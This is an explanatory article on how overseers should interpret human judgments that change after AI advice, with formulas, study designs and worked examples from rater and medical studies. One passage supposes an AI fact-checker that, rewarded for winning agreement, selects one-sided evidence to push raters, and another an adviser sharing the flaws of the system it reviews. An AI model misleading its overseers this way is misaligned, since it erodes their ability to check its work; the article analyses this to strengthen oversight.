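# When AI-assisted and unaided human judgments disagree: what the difference tells overseers

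## The two verdicts and how they are obtained

People who judge cases with the help of an AI system sometimes reach a different verdict from the one they reach alone. This happens to radiologists reading X-rays and to the raters AI companies pay to check what other AI systems write. Whoever is responsible for the result then has two verdicts from the same judge and must decide how to interpret the difference.

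Suppose a rater is marking sentences from a chatbot's answers as accurate or inaccurate. One sentence gives 1871 as the year a lighthouse went into service. The rater searches the web, finds a tourist page with the same year, and marks the sentence accurate. The rater then receives a report from an AI fact-checker. It quotes a harbour archive that gives 1873, explains why the archive is the better source, and concludes that the sentence is inaccurate. The rater changes the mark to inaccurate.

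The lighthouse is invented but the job is real. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, hired people online to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models, some of them alone and others with an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a rating. (They compared separate groups of raters, so they did not record any one person changing a mark in this way.)

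The rater first gives an unaided verdict, which is their judgment on a case without seeing any AI advice. The aided verdict is the same rater's judgment on the same case with AI advice. If the two differ, we call it a changed verdict. A helpful change goes from wrong to right, and a harmful change goes from right to wrong.

### Three explanations of the same change

Perhaps the report gave the rater new information. The archive page exists and is relevant to the question, and the rater had missed it. If the rater had found it in the first search, the first mark would presumably have been "inaccurate" too.

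The rater may have deferred, skimming or skipping the quotation and changing their verdict because the fact-checker is usually right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of methods for keeping advanced AI safe, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer. Deferring can still be reasonable. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) say a sensible person might follow a simple rule of answering when they know the answer and otherwise going with the model. The rater may instead have been persuaded, meaning they followed the argument but changed their verdict because it read well rather than because of what it established.

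Or perhaps the report made no difference. The rater may have been undecided from the start and might have marked the sentence inaccurate on another day without help. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists inattention, fatigue and ambiguous instructions among the ordinary reasons people contradict themselves.

A rater who learned something, a rater who deferred to the machine and a rater who merely wavered all leave the same record, "accurate" and then "inaccurate", so nobody can tell them apart from the record alone. Looking up the right answer doesn't help. If 1873 is correct, all three end up with the right mark, even though the second deferred to a machine that happened to be right and the third got lucky. Real information doesn't guarantee a helpful change either. Jain and colleagues told their raters that the quotations did come from the web pages named, but warned that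 the evidence might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. The archive, for example, could have a typing error in it.

An investigator can learn more by changing what the rater sees. Jain and colleagues gave different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output: search results only, search results with quoted evidence, the rating alone, the rating with a confidence score, and so on up to the full report. Raters who see quotations without a conclusion have much less to defer to, though the choice of quotations can still favor one side. Those who see only the word "inaccurate" get no evidence about the claim itself. Asking raters again without a report shows how often their marks change anyway. Because these comparisons cover many cases, they can show that deference is common in a group of raters, but not whether a particular rater deferred on a particular sentence.

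### Adviser, judge and overseer

Psychologists who study advice-taking call the person who decides the judge and the source of advice the adviser. Here the adviser is an AI system, though in older experiments it was usually another person. The overseer is responsible for the process and must decide what to do about a changed verdict. In the lighthouse case, the fact-checker is the adviser, the rater is the judge, and the overseer is the company that collects the marks, perhaps to train its next chatbot. The overseer often sees the marks but very little of how the judge arrived at them.

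The overseer's problem is hardest where the judge could not have checked the case alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The term also covers proposed methods that use AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can suggest just processing a large number of items. The overseer wants the help to change some verdicts, because it would be useless if it never did. A change alone is therefore not a warning sign, even though the adviser may be the same kind of system as the one under supervision.

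Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, according to the definitions that Raees and Papangelis (2026) collect from the research in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Both terms describe what happened in a case, whereas automation bias is a tendency in a person. Recchia and colleagues define it as assuming that a machine's solutions are correct and paying too little attention to information that contradicts them.

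For a yes/no question there are only eight combinations of unaided verdict, advice and aided verdict, and Raees and Papangelis set out all of them. In the vocabulary of changes they look like this:

| Unaided verdict | Advice | Aided verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful change, towards the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful change, towards the advice (over-reliance) |
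| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Helpful change, away from the advice |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Harmful change, away from the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | No change (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | No change; the judge resisted bad advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No change; judge and adviser shared an error |
| Right | Right | Right | No change; judge and adviser were both right |

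In the third and fourth rows, the judge drops an answer that the adviser has just confirmed, which deference cannot explain. Either the judge wavered, or something in the details of the advice undermined its conclusion. Many such cases therefore hint at ordinary inconsistency.

In the last two rows, judge and adviser agreed from the start, so it is also unclear whether the judge relied on the adviser at all. An older way of scoring counts a shared error as over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) argues that nobody can infer reliance from such cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) excludes them by defining the level of reliance as the probability that the decision-maker ends up with the AI's answer, given that the human's answer and the AI's differ.

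There is also a dispute about whether the outcome of one case is a fair test of reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates "outcome-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the advice turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the adviser could be expected to do better than the judge. A rater who accepts a wrong answer from a fact-checker with a far better record than their own has over-relied by the outcome-graded standard, but behaved sensibly by the strategy-graded one. An overseer setting a policy for thousands of cases will care more about strategy-graded reliance, but still needs the outcome-graded standard to find out which sentences are now marked incorrectly.

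### Three ways to obtain the pair

Most laboratory studies ask for the unaided verdict first and then let the judge revise it. In a typical trial, from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes/no prediction and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. The participant then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and has to identify the features the AI highlighted, as a check that they read carefully. Finally, they make a second prediction and rate their confidence again. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 use a similar sequence. The advantage is that both verdicts come from one person on the same case, minutes apart, and every change is recorded. Recchia and colleagues asked for probabilities before and after a conversation with a language model, which also records changes that leave the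 verdict the same, such as a move from 55 to 80 percent.

Giving a first answer may affect the second. A judge who has committed to "accurate" may defend it, or may read the advice looking for support. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, on breast ultrasound, raises this kind of confirmation bias as a possible problem in answer-first designs. Some researchers deliberately require a first answer to make people think before they defer. So the aided verdict of a judge who answered first may not match the one the same judge would give with the advice on screen from the beginning. Many real workplaces show the advice from the beginning because it saves time, according to Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*. Which arrangement produces better verdicts is a separate question for experiment.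 Answering first also gives the judge a second look at the case. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, notes that when radiologists in one experiment received AI predictions only on reviewing the same 50 cases again, the comparison combined the effect of the AI with the effect of looking twice. A control group that looks twice without advice would help to separate the two effects.

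In the second design, the same judge sees the case twice, once with advice and once without, far enough apart to forget it. Medical device testing often uses this design. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US regulator's guidance for makers of software that flags possible abnormalities on scans, recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same cases to avoid memory bias. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used a 28-day gap and randomized whether participants began with or without the AI, so that the effect of practice would not be mistaken for an effect of the AI. A long gap can lead participants to drop out. In this study, 17 of the 68 people who enrolled missed the second session, and those who come back may differ from those who don't.

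Here the judge has no recent answer to defend, and can see the advice alongside the case as in normal work. But the third explanation is hard to rule out with this design. Four weeks later, the judge may be more tired or more careful, and some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the AI. The remedy is to measure separately how often verdicts change without AI. For *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays in two rounds, at least three weeks apart, with no AI in either. The six busiest annotators in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) labelled some of their images again after five months. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring people who rate chatbot answers in the same way, by inserting an item they have already rated.

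Suppose a judge reverses 8 verdicts in 100 between two unaided readings, and 20 in 100 between an unaided reading and an aided one. The judge would have reversed about 8 even if the adviser had no effect, but the overseer can't tell from these rates which of the 20 reversals would have happened anyway.

Random variation in a radiologist's readings can make the AI look more helpful than it is. If a radiologist reads a case unusually badly without AI, that one reading makes the radiologist look weak and the improvement with AI look large. Martin avoids this by measuring each radiologist's unaided ability on all the other cases.

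In the third design, the investigator randomly assigns judges to work with or without advice and compares the groups. Jain and colleagues did this with ten non-overlapping sets of raters. In a variant, each judge works both with and without advice, but never on the same case. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* reports an example in which 107 radiologists each read 60 cases, randomly assigned to come with or without AI predictions. In either version, judges have no first answer to defend or earlier reading to remember, and random assignment lets the investigator attribute the difference to the advice. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, also compare assisted and unassisted ratings of the same items, but they call the comparisons observational and do not treat them as causal effects of the assistance.

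When the aided and unaided judgments come from separate groups, an overseer can't tell which judgments the AI changed. Suppose the unaided group gets 70 of 100 cases right and the aided group gets 75. That gain could come from five helpful changes and no harmful ones, or from thirty helpful changes and twenty-five harmful ones. The averages are the same in both situations, but an overseer would want to respond to them very differently.

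Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right recovers some of the missing information. Shi and colleagues report human accuracy separately for the items the AI got wrong and the items it got right. They note that assistance can raise overall accuracy while lowering it on the items the AI got wrong, where human corrections matter most. Jain and colleagues, who compare separate groups, similarly define over-reliance as raters with the assistant doing worse than raters without it on the cases where the assistant is wrong. This definition applies to groups and doesn't identify individual raters who over-relied.

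Tejeda and colleagues try to estimate the missing verdict with a statistical model. They use trials without AI to estimate each person's skill and each image's difficulty, and from these they infer what the person would probably have answered alone on a trial with AI. The model assumes that a judge who already agrees with the AI keeps their answer, and that one who disagrees switches with some probability, which the researchers want to estimate. This probability depends on how confident the judge and the AI are and on which AI system gave the advice. The assumption is reasonable, but it excludes the unusual rows of the table, where a judge abandons an answer that the AI shares.

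### With and without an answer key

Judging a change "helpful" or "harmful" requires a reference answer. Researchers mostly choose questions that already have an answer key, and those keys come from people. Jain and colleagues took theirs from high-quality human raters. Martin counts a diagnosis as correct when it agrees with the average of five expert radiologists. Shi and colleagues admitted a dataset only if at least 90 percent of its labels were accurate, which is strict for the field but still allows up to one wrong label in ten. Where the key is wrong, a helpful change is recorded as harmful.

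Outside the laboratory, there is often no answer key. The question of when the lighthouse opened has a correct answer that somebody could find with enough effort, but scalable oversight is about cases where that effort is out of reach. Bowman and colleagues describe overseers who have a capable but untrustworthy AI system and no straightforward way to be certain that any of their decisions are correct. Their own experiment used exam and reading-comprehension questions with known answers, so that they could score the participants afterwards. An overseer who applies the rate of helpful and harmful changes from such an experiment to questions that nobody can score is assuming that judges and advisers behave much the same on both.

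Other questions have no single answer to look up. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* gives the example of liberal and conservative raters who judge the tone of political writing differently because each group consistently applies its own standard. Neither group is making a mistake. Jain and colleagues go further, and consider humans more accurate than any AI, by definition, about their own preferences. On that view, advice about what a person wants can still be useful, but it can't overrule that person.

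A judge's own later opinion can substitute for an answer key. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses data in which annotators reviewed their earlier labels and written reasons and said whether these still made sense. A label counts as an error if the annotator no longer stands by it. For people working alone, this is a fair test of whether a judgment was considered or careless. The result is harder to interpret when an AI has given advice between the original judgment and the review, because the advice may also have shaped the later opinion.

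## How probable it is that the changed verdict is right

An overseer who can't check each disputed case may still know how much more accurate the judges are overall with advice, and how often they change their verdicts. For yes/no questions, these two numbers are enough to calculate how often a changed verdict is right.

### Accuracy gained and verdicts changed

On a yes/no question, every changed verdict is either a helpful change or a harmful one. Let h be the helpful changes as a share of all cases, and m the harmful ones. The share of verdicts that changed, D, is h + m. Each helpful change adds a right verdict and each harmful change removes one, so the gain in accuracy, G, is h − m. Adding the two equations gives D + G = 2h. Dividing by 2D then gives the share of changes that were helpful:

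P(aided right given a change) = h/D = 1/2 + G/(2D)

Suppose advice raises two groups of judges from 60 right verdicts in 100 to 70. The first group changed 30 verdicts, 20 for the better and 10 for the worse, so the aided verdict is right in 20 of its 30 disputed cases. The second group changed only 12, and the aided verdict is right in 11 of them. A perfect adjudicator of the disputed cases would raise the first group from 70 right verdicts to 80, but the second only from 70 to 71. Further checking is therefore worth much more in the first group, even though the advice improved both groups equally.

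If G is zero, a changed verdict has an even chance of being right. If advice lowers accuracy, the unaided verdict is more likely to be right than the changed one.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues asked 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, to assess videos of Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet that can develop into cancer. The doctors judged each video with and without an AI system, and pathologists had already established the right answers from tissue samples. In 1,034 pairs of verdicts, 91 went from wrong without the AI to right with it, and 31 went from right to wrong. D is 11.8 percent and G is 5.8 percentage points, so the formula gives a 75 percent probability that a changed verdict is right, the same as dividing 91 by 122.

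A hospital using the same AI system would not have its own versions of the 91 and the 31, because counting them requires knowing the right answer for every changed case. It might know D from its own records and take G from a trial like this one. If its doctors and patients resemble those in the trial, the formula then estimates the average probability that a changed verdict there is right. The probability for an easy or a hard case can be far from that average.

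### More than two answers

If a question has three or more possible answers, a judge can also move from one wrong answer to another. Let w be the share of cases where this happens. D is now h + m + w, and the probability that the aided verdict is right becomes 1/2 + (G − w)/(2D).

If 10 of the 30 changes were from wrong to wrong, the same rise from 60 to 70 means that 15 were helpful and 5 harmful. The aided verdict is then right in half of the disputed cases, the unaided verdict in a sixth, and neither in a third. If 18 were from wrong to wrong, the aided verdict is right in only 11 of the 30 cases and the unaided verdict in one. An overseer who must choose between the two should still pick the aided verdict, since it is eleven times as likely to be right. But in most of these cases both verdicts are wrong, so neither choice would be correct.

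An overseer who knows G and D but not w can still set limits on how often the aided verdict is right. With a gain of 10 and 30 changes, between 10 and 20 of the changes were helpful. The number is 10 if no change was harmful, and 20 if none was from wrong to wrong. The aided verdict is therefore right in between a third and two thirds of the disputed cases.

### When separate groups give only averages

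If one group of judges works with advice and another without it, nobody observes D, but the two groups' averages limit what it could be. If the unaided judges get 60 of 100 yes/no cases right and the aided judges get 70 right, there are 40 unaided errors and 30 aided ones. The fewest verdicts change if the aided errors all fall on cases that the unaided judges also got wrong. There are then 10 changes, all helpful. The most verdicts change if the two sets of errors never overlap, which makes 40 helpful changes and 30 harmful ones. A changed verdict is therefore right between 57 percent (40 in 70) and 100 percent of the time.

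If the unaided and AI-assisted error rates add up to less than 100 percent, the lower limit on the probability that a changed verdict is right is the unaided rate divided by the sum of the two. The endoscopists were wrong 324 times without AI and 264 times with it, so their error rates alone would have put this probability between 55 and 100 percent. That range includes the true figure of 75 percent but is too wide to be much help in deciding what to do about a disputed scan.

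Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right, as Jain and colleagues and Shi and colleagues do, narrows the range for how often a changed verdict is right. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of the 100 cases. On those, advice raises the judges from 50 right verdicts to 66. On the other 20, it lowers them from 10 to 4. The totals are still 60 and 70, but there must be at least 16 helpful changes and at least 6 harmful ones, so at most 73 percent of changed verdicts (16 in 22) are right. The lower limit is 59 percent, which is the share that would be right if each set had as many changes as its totals allow.

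The probability that a changed verdict is right is exactly 73 percent if judges who already agree with the AI keep their answers, as Tejeda and colleagues assume in their statistical model. The smallest possible numbers of changes are then the actual numbers. In the endoscopy data, this assumption gives too high an estimate. The doctors gained 75 right verdicts where the AI was right and lost 15 where it was wrong, which would give 75 in 90, or 83 percent, but the true figure is 75 percent. The estimate is too high because in 16 of the changes the doctors abandoned an unaided verdict that the AI agreed with, and 11 of those 16 changes were harmful.

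### The adviser's record on contested cases

Another way to estimate the probability starts from the adviser. When the adviser contradicts the judge on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Let p be the probability that it is the adviser. Let s1 be the rate at which judges switch to the adviser's answer when it is right, and s0 the rate at which they switch when it is wrong. Right switches make up p·s1 of the contested cases and wrong switches make up (1 − p)·s0, so:

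P(right given a switch to the advice) = p·s1 / (p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0)

Suppose judges switch to right advice 60 percent of the time and to wrong advice 50 percent of the time. If the adviser is right on 70 of 100 contested cases, they make 42 right switches and 15 wrong ones, so a switch is right with probability 0.74. If the adviser is right on only 10 of the 100, they make 6 right switches and 45 wrong ones, so the probability is only 0.12, and the number of cases the judges get right falls from 90 before the advice to 51 after it.

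The judges are equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both examples, but the advisers differ, and judges with this level of discernment can't make up for a bad adviser. Their preference for right advice multiplies the odds that the adviser is right by s1/s0, which here is only 1.2. For a switch to be right half the time when p is 0.1, they would have to accept right advice nine times as often as wrong advice. If s1 equals s0, the formula reduces to p. The judge's switch then gives the overseer no information beyond the adviser's reliability on contested cases, which the overseer could have looked up without asking the judge.

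An adviser's accuracy when it disagrees with a judge can be very different from its overall accuracy. If a judge is wrong on 5 cases in 100 and an adviser is wrong on 10 others, they disagree on 15 cases, and the adviser is right on 5 of them. The adviser is 90 percent accurate overall, but it is wrong two times out of three when it contradicts this judge. It could still be very useful to a weaker judge.

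*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) builds on the same observation, that advice can improve a person's judgment only by contradicting it. The paper describes people as rejecting accurate advice and accepting wrong advice at rates that vary from person to person and with the confidence of both the person and the AI. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that rates measured in one group of judges hold in another. The paper proposes an AI adviser that learns how a particular person decides and responds to advice, and withholds advice that would probably do more harm than good. With the switching rates above, and leaving aside the time that advice takes, the adviser would withhold advice whenever p is below about 0.45.

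In the endoscopy experiment, the AI contradicted the doctors' unaided verdict 310 times and was right 240 times, so p was 0.77. The doctors adopted its answer in 36 percent of the cases where it was right and 29 percent of those where it was wrong. Of their 106 switches to the AI's answer, 86 were right, or 81 percent. Most of that accuracy came from the AI, since switching at random would have been right 77 percent of the time. When the doctors kept their own verdict, they were wrong in 154 of 204 cases, so they were no better at choosing when to reject the AI's answer than when to accept it.

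The 81 percent cannot be assumed to hold in a clinic, because more than half of the videos showed cancer or abnormal tissue that can precede it, while most patients with Barrett's esophagus have neither. A different mix of cases changes how often the AI is right when it contradicts a doctor, which in turn changes the percentage.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the rate at which judges reverse themselves without advice, which was 8 in 100 in the earlier example. Only a higher rate of reversal is evidence of the adviser's influence.

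For yes/no questions, noise adds to D in the first formula but contributes nothing to G. A judge who is equally accurate on two unaided readings has a G of zero between them, so exactly half of the changes are helpful. If the judges who changed 30 verdicts in 100 and gained 10 would also reverse 10 in 100 between two unaided readings, about five of those reversals will be helpful and five harmful. That leaves 20 changes caused by the adviser, 15 of them helpful, so those changes are right 75 percent of the time. The overseer can't tell the two kinds of change apart, and so still has to use 67 percent for any particular changed verdict.

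This subtraction assumes noise is the same with and without advice, which may be false. A judge who is unsure of an answer may stick with it after an adviser confirms it. When the AI agreed with the endoscopists' unaided verdicts, they changed only 16 of 724, or about 2 percent. That is probably below their noise floor, because the AI had confirmed their answers and because the AI and the doctors are more likely to agree on easy cases.

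Measured noise floors can be high. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, participants compared pairs of replies to their own questions. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68 percent of cases, and otherwise switched sides or called it a draw. The figure was 74 percent where they had first rated one reply "much better" and 59 percent where they had rated it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the task is close to what AI companies ask of their raters. If an AI had advised these people between the two sessions and 30 percent of their preferences had changed, that would have been no evidence that the AI influenced anyone.

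Experts also change their judgments, and how often depends on the case. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists from eight US states read 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis 92 percent of the time for invasive cancer, 84 percent for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), and only 53 percent for atypia (a benign but abnormal finding). By contrast, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated how similar two chatbot replies were gave highly stable ratings after a substantial delay, even with the replies in reverse order.

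An overseer therefore needs a noise floor for the kind of case in dispute. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, so a floor averaged over all cases will be too low for them. The delay between the repeated unaided judgments should also match the delay between the unaided and assisted ones. In Ren (2026), *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, 114 students gave an initial and a final answer to each task without any AI, while other students consulted ChatGPT between the two. A control group like this measures changes of mind within one sitting, but not how much judges vary between readings weeks apart.

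The adviser can be inconsistent too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers was better. On average they reversed about 14 percent of their verdicts. The reversals were concentrated in a few questions. Each model had a reversal rate above 20 percent on eight of the 29 questions, and no reversals on at least eight others. These are old models, and newer ones may be more consistent. An overseer can easily check for this by running the adviser again. If it gives the opposite advice, a judge who changed their verdict because of the first run did so for a poor reason.

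### Why an ideal reasoner would prefer the aided verdict

So far the aided verdict has had no special status, but there is a general argument for preferring it. The aided judge has seen everything the unaided judge saw, plus the advice.

The statistician I. J. Good turned this thought into a theorem in 1967, proving that someone who reasons ideally never lowers their expected utility by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

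Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60% chance that a sentence is accurate. In 100 such cases, the rater expects a fact-checker's report to contradict the sentence 40 times, and the sentence to be inaccurate in 30 of those. The rater expects the report to support the sentence the other 60 times, and the sentence to be accurate in 50 of those. A rater who ignores the report should always answer "accurate", and expects to be right 60 times. A rater who follows the report expects to be right 30 + 50 = 80 times. If the report were too weak to make "inaccurate" more likely than "accurate" even when it contradicted the sentence, the rater could read it, still answer "accurate", and expect to be right 60 times.

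The general proof has the same structure. Let f(j,k) be the part of choice j's expected utility that comes from cases where the evidence is k. Someone who decides without looking at the evidence must make the same choice for every k, and gets at best maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k). Someone who looks first can make the best choice for each k, and gets Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k). The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and it is larger unless a single choice is best for every k.

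For an ideal judge, then, G can't be negative in expectation, and a changed verdict should be right at least half the time. This is what the judge expects before seeing the evidence, so a particular piece of evidence can still lead the judge from a right answer to a wrong one.

The theorem also assumes that getting and using the evidence takes no time, effort or money. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that experts can spend a lot of time reconciling AI advice with their own contrary judgment. The theorem further assumes that the reasoner has exact probabilities. Someone who can only say that the chance is between 30 and 60 percent, for example, has imprecise ones. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not carry over to such people under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

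In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a related rule for trusting one's later self, the reflection principle. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) states it as Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r, where Cr₀ is a person's degree of belief now and Cr₁ is their degree of belief later. If you learned only that tomorrow you will be 90 percent sure that a sentence is inaccurate, you should be 90 percent sure today. So your belief today should equal the average of the beliefs you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think you are to hold each one. An unaided judge who obeys the principle would defer to their own aided verdict as they would to an expert's.

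Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a weaker version with the example of a weather forecaster. At 6 p.m. the forecaster announces a 50 percent chance of rain, but under the forecaster's own procedures, any data that could arrive overnight would bring the figure below 20 percent by 8 a.m. The evening forecast is flawed because the forecaster already knows the evidence will lead to a lower figure. Van Fraassen concludes that a present opinion must at least lie within the range of opinions one might come to hold.

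The same reasoning can warn raters of a problem before they read the fact-checker's report. Suppose a rater is 50 percent sure of a sentence but knows that any report the fact-checker could write will leave them 90 percent sure. Either they should already be more confident, or they expect the report to move them further than its evidence warrants.

### Judges who update badly

Spohn (2023) notes that philosophers now know the reflection principle holds only under restrictions. Briggs collects the counterexamples. In one, you know you are about to take a drug that makes people 99 percent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. In another, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget it and put the chance that you had spaghetti at 10 percent. In both cases your later self is no expert, so you should keep your present belief.

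According to Briggs, the principle does hold if you are certain that you will update correctly on your evidence and that the evidence will be true. Few people can be certain of either, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else, in which you take the later degree of belief, r, and subtract the amount by which you expect it to exceed what your evidence will support.

In the example, you are 90 percent sure that a magician called Persi knows how a coin landed, but he is so eloquent that he will convince you completely whether he knows or not. If he says "heads", there is a 90 percent chance that he is reporting what he knows and a 5 percent chance that he has guessed correctly. You should therefore be 95 percent sure of heads, but you will leave the conversation 100 percent sure, so the discount is 5 points. For the flying drug, the discount removes the effect of the later belief entirely.

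An overseer can treat a persuasive AI adviser the way they would treat Persi. If raters who are completely certain after reading the adviser's reports are right 95 percent of the time on cases with known answers, the overseer should treat their certainty as 95 percent confidence. The distortion is too small to justify discarding the aided verdict.

Mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel out. Briggs discusses an imaginary "Rational Joe", who sometimes gives his evidence too much weight and sometimes too little, and expects these errors to balance. Joe can still trust his later self on average. Raters whose tiredness or carelessness causes errors in no particular direction are in a similar position, but raters whom fluent writing always pushes towards agreement are not.

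### Evidence selected by an interested adviser

A judge who updates perfectly on true evidence can still gain nothing from an adviser. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a court judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the result in full. The court judge knows how the investigation works.

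With no investigation, the court judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead the court judge to convict only the 30 percent who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that flags every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. In 100 cases, it flags 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. A flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, which in this model is just enough for a conviction. The court judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to produce convictions.

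Without the test, the court judge was right in 70 cases. With it, the court judge is right about 30 of the 60 convicted and all 40 of the acquitted, so the total is still 70. The prosecutor's test has changed 60 percent of the verdicts (D) without improving accuracy (G is zero), and a changed verdict is right half the time. This is consistent with Good's theorem, under which evidence won't make the expected result worse but need not improve it. The court judge also satisfies the reflection principle, since 60 beliefs at 50 percent and 40 at zero average out to the original 30 percent.

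The court judge avoids a loss only by knowing how the prosecutor chose the test. Suppose the prosecutor secretly switches to a looser test that flags 50 of the 70 innocent defendants, and the judge still convicts everyone flagged. The judge now convicts 80 defendants, and only 30 of these changed verdicts (37.5 percent) are right. Total right verdicts fall from 70 to 50. Running several tests and reporting only the incriminating results could do similar damage.

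An AI fact-checker could do the same with genuine quotations if its search favored sources on one side, so the rater needs to know how it searched as well as what it found. The fact-checker counts as an interested adviser if, for example, its training rewarded it for winning raters' agreement whether or not the answer was right. The overseer can design the investigation instead, by fixing in advance which sources the fact-checker must search and requiring it to report everything relevant it finds there.

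### An adviser that shares the flaws of the system under review

Even an honest adviser can miss the errors that the overseer most needs it to catch. If the adviser is a copy of the system the judge is checking, or has learned the same mistakes, it will tend to approve that system's errors.

There is some evidence that AI evaluators can share a preference that users don't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI evaluators chose replies that drew on the user's personal history substantially more often than the users did. Advice from those evaluators on which reply to prefer would push people towards a style that many did not want. The experiment didn't test whether an evaluator makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the reply, so it is only suggestive here.

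Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 sentences, of which 200 are wrong. Raters working alone catch 120 of the errors and also flag 80 accurate sentences, so they are right on 840 of the 1,000. Their AI adviser makes all the same mistakes as the chatbot, so it marks every sentence accurate. It misses all 200 errors but is still right 80 percent of the time, which may seem good.

The adviser contradicts the raters only on the 200 sentences they flagged, and it is right about the 80 false alarms, so p is 0.4. With the same switching rates as before, the raters drop 48 of the false alarms and 60 of the real errors, so 44 percent of the changed verdicts are right. Overall accuracy falls only from 84 percent to just under 83, but the raters catch 60 errors instead of 120. An overseer who wants to find the chatbot's mistakes should therefore count the errors caught with and without advice. Replacing the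 adviser with a different model helps only if the new one makes mistakes on different sentences.

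## Laboratory studies of people who revise a judgment after advice

To use the switching formula, an overseer needs to know how readily judges accept right and wrong advice. Psychologists usually trace their standard experiment on advice-taking to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* by Sniezek and Buckley (1995).

In a typical version, the judge answers a numerical question alone, such as how many calories an orange contains. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate, usually without meeting the adviser, and gives a final estimate. Some experimenters pay for accuracy. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves:

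weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first estimates that an orange has 100 calories, the adviser says 60 and the judge settles on 90, the weight of advice is (90 − 100)/(60 − 100), or 0.25. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. The weight measures how far the judge moved toward the advice, not whether the estimate improved. Going from 100 to 90 makes the estimate more accurate if the orange has 70 calories, but less accurate if it has 110. The weight is also unreliable when the advice is close to the judge's first estimate. If the adviser had said 98 and the judge had settled on 95, the weight would be 2.5, although the estimate moved by only five calories. Researchers therefore cap the weight or leave such cases out.

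### How far people move

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their judgments 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 percent when the description was neutral, and 48 percent when it suggested good advice. The description was the only factor that independently predicted how much weight participants gave the advice. Participants' age, gender and culture made no difference.

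Bailey and colleagues treat moving halfway as the rational response if the adviser means well and the two estimates are independent. Suppose the orange has 85 calories. The judge's estimate of 100 is off by 15 and the adviser's 60 is off by 25, but their average, 80, is off by only 5, because one estimate is too high and the other too low, so the errors partly cancel. When both estimates are too high or both too low, the average is more accurate than the worse estimate and less accurate than the better one. A judge who can't tell which estimate is better therefore does well to average them.

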